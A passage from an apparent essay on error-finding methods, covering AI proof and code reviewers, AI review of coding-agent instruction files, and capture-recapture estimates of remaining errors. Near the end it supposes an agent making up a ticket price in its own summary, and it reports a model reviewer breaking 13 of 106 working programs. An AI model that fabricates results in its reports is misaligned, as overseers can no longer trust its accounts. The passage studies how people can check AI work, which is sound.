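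If only one proof in ten were flawed, the same error rates would make about 70% of the checker's rejections false alarms. Ten flawed proofs are also too few to show that it never accepts one, since its true miss rate could be as high as 26%. A simpler checker that read the proof one sentence at a time also got 18 of the 21 right. It accepted one flawed proof and rejected two valid ones, so the strict rule may only have replaced a missed flaw with a false alarm.

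#### Code

Models have become good at finding bugs that people overlook. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each with a known bug. Reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change went into the program, and developers had discovered the other half later. In its five most serious comments on each change, Claude Opus 5 identified 79.6% of the bugs reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Overall, it found 71.9%, while Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, found 47.7%. Each Opus 5 review cost about three dollars and took ten minutes.

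The remaining bugs are often hard for people to find too. The models did worse on large changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. Their detection rates were also up to 25.5% lower on two private collections of code at one large company. Finding a bug in those collections more often required knowledge of the rest of the project, as did finding the flaw in Ariane 5's software.

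The benchmark counts the bugs that models find, but not their false alarms. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. Developers turn down suggestions for many reasons, so the share they reject isn't a false alarm rate, but someone still has to read the rejected suggestions.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the harm a mistaken review can do. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems, then had one of the two models review each draft and submit a final version without running the code.

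| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 (71.6%) | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 (71.6%) | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 (91.4%) | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 (91.4%) | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 |

In this experiment, the models' ability mattered more than whether a different model reviewed the draft. GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts but made the stronger model's drafts worse, breaking 13 of 106 working programs. Claude Opus 4.7 working alone solved two more problems than the most useful pairing, at about half the cost. People often recommend a different model as the reviewer because it may have different blind spots, but different models can also share one. Schwartz found that three of them missed the same term.

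A reviewer that can only comment would do less damage, since a person could ignore its mistaken objections. Letting the reviewer run the code would also help, because a test would expose many of the programs it broke.

#### Instructions for agents

Many projects now include files of instructions for coding agents, such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. An error in one of these files can affect everything the agent does afterwards, but reviewers may mistake them for documentation. One file included an instruction to build a program with a version of the Go language that didn't exist yet.

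Yang and colleagues sorted 2,870 changes, all to such files. In 949 of them, reviewers commented on other parts of the pull request but not on the instructions. Only about 28% of the 2,870 received a comment that raised a real concern about the instructions.

The researchers then tested whether AI reviewers could make up for this. They collected 1,912 valid concerns that people had raised and gave the same changes, with the rest of each project, to three coding agents running on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-v4-pro. Each agent found between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns, and together they found 6.9%. One agent praised how a file handled a folder that didn't exist.

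Authors later acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one agent found, so the missed concerns weren't all trivial. The 71% is partly a result of the method, because the researchers counted an author's later action as one sign that a concern was sound. The comparison with 55% is more informative, although the 55% is based on at most 132 concerns.

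The same generation of models found around half or more of the bugs in the code benchmark, so the tiny percentages here need explaining. The scoring was strict, and agents got credit only for concerns that a person had also raised. About a third of the people's concerns were that something was missing, and a reviewer could suggest many sensible additions without including the one the person wanted. Others were about whether a rule was worth having, which often depends on what the maintainers want. The result is good evidence that these agents don't reproduce people's reviews of instruction files, but weaker evidence that their comments were useless.

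### Estimating how many errors remain

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many errors neither of them found. Biologists use the same method, known as *capture–recapture*, to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If they also found half of all the errors, their 10 imply a total of 20. In general, the estimate is

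N ≈ n₁n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and m is the number they have in common. The two reviewers found 16 different errors between them, so four should remain.

This estimate assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. If both neglect the same steps, the assumption fails and the estimate is too low. For example, if the draft had another 20 errors in steps that neither reviewer opened, the reviewers would still find 12 and 10 errors, with 6 in common, and the estimate would still be 20. But the true total would be 40, with 24 errors left instead of four.

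More generally, let a and b be the chances that the two reviewers find a particular error, with averages ā and b̄ over all errors. If c is the covariance of a and b, which is positive when the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the estimate comes to about

N × āb̄ / (āb̄ + c).

In the example, ā is 0.3, b̄ is 0.25 and c is 0.075, so the estimate is half the true number. When reviewers have different specialities, c can be negative, which makes the estimate too high.

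The code benchmark gives a realistic idea of how large the formula's error is, because all its bugs are known. For every 100 bugs, human reviewers caught 50, Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9, and 39.8 were caught by both. The formula estimates a total of 50 × 71.9 / 39.8 ≈ 90 bugs. Since the people and the model together caught about 82, the formula predicts that about eight remain, but the true number is 18.

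The estimate is far less accurate for the three agents that reviewed instruction files. They found 75, 62 and 25 of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. If the agents had found concerns independently, the overlaps between pairs of agents would have totaled about four concerns, but the published counts imply 33. With those overlaps, the three-reviewer formula gives a total of about 245 concerns, roughly an eighth of the 1,912. A team that relied on agreement between these agents would have concluded that together they had found more than half of the concerns, when they had found 7%.

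Two human reviewers with the same training may be just as misleading, since they are likely to agree about which steps are routine. The estimate of remaining errors is more useful as a warning. If it is high, there are probably at least that many errors left, unless the reviewers concentrated on different things.

### Cost and dependence on the reviewer's judgement

The methods differ in how much work they add and in who decides where to look.

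| Method | Main cost | What determines where reviewers look | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of assumptions | Producing an accurate list | The list, then the reviewer | Anything missing from the list |
| Cognitive forcing | Reviewers' time and patience | The questions and the reviewer | Errors the reviewer doesn't recognise |
| Usage-based reading | Ranking the uses in advance | The ranking | Uses nobody foresaw |
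| Audit sample | A full check of each sampled step | Chance | Rare errors |
| Planted errors | Making and removing them | The reviewer, with extra practice | Errors unlike the planted ones |
| Machine checking | A few dollars or less per code change, plus false alarms | The model, which can cover every step | Errors the model misunderstands |
| Two separate reviews | Twice the reading | Both reviewers | Steps that both neglect |

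Machine checking and random sampling depend least on the reviewer's sense of importance, though a model that reports only its five most serious findings also filters by importance. The two methods work well together because a machine can easily check every step, and a person can estimate how often it passes an error by fully checking a random sample of the steps it passed. If a check of 60 such steps finds no errors, the error rate among the passed steps is probably below 5%. Checking only the steps the machine flagged would reveal its false alarms but none of the errors it missed.

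The person doing the sampling also needs to use the original sources. Someone who checks a ticket price against the agent's own summary will find a match even if the agent made the price up.
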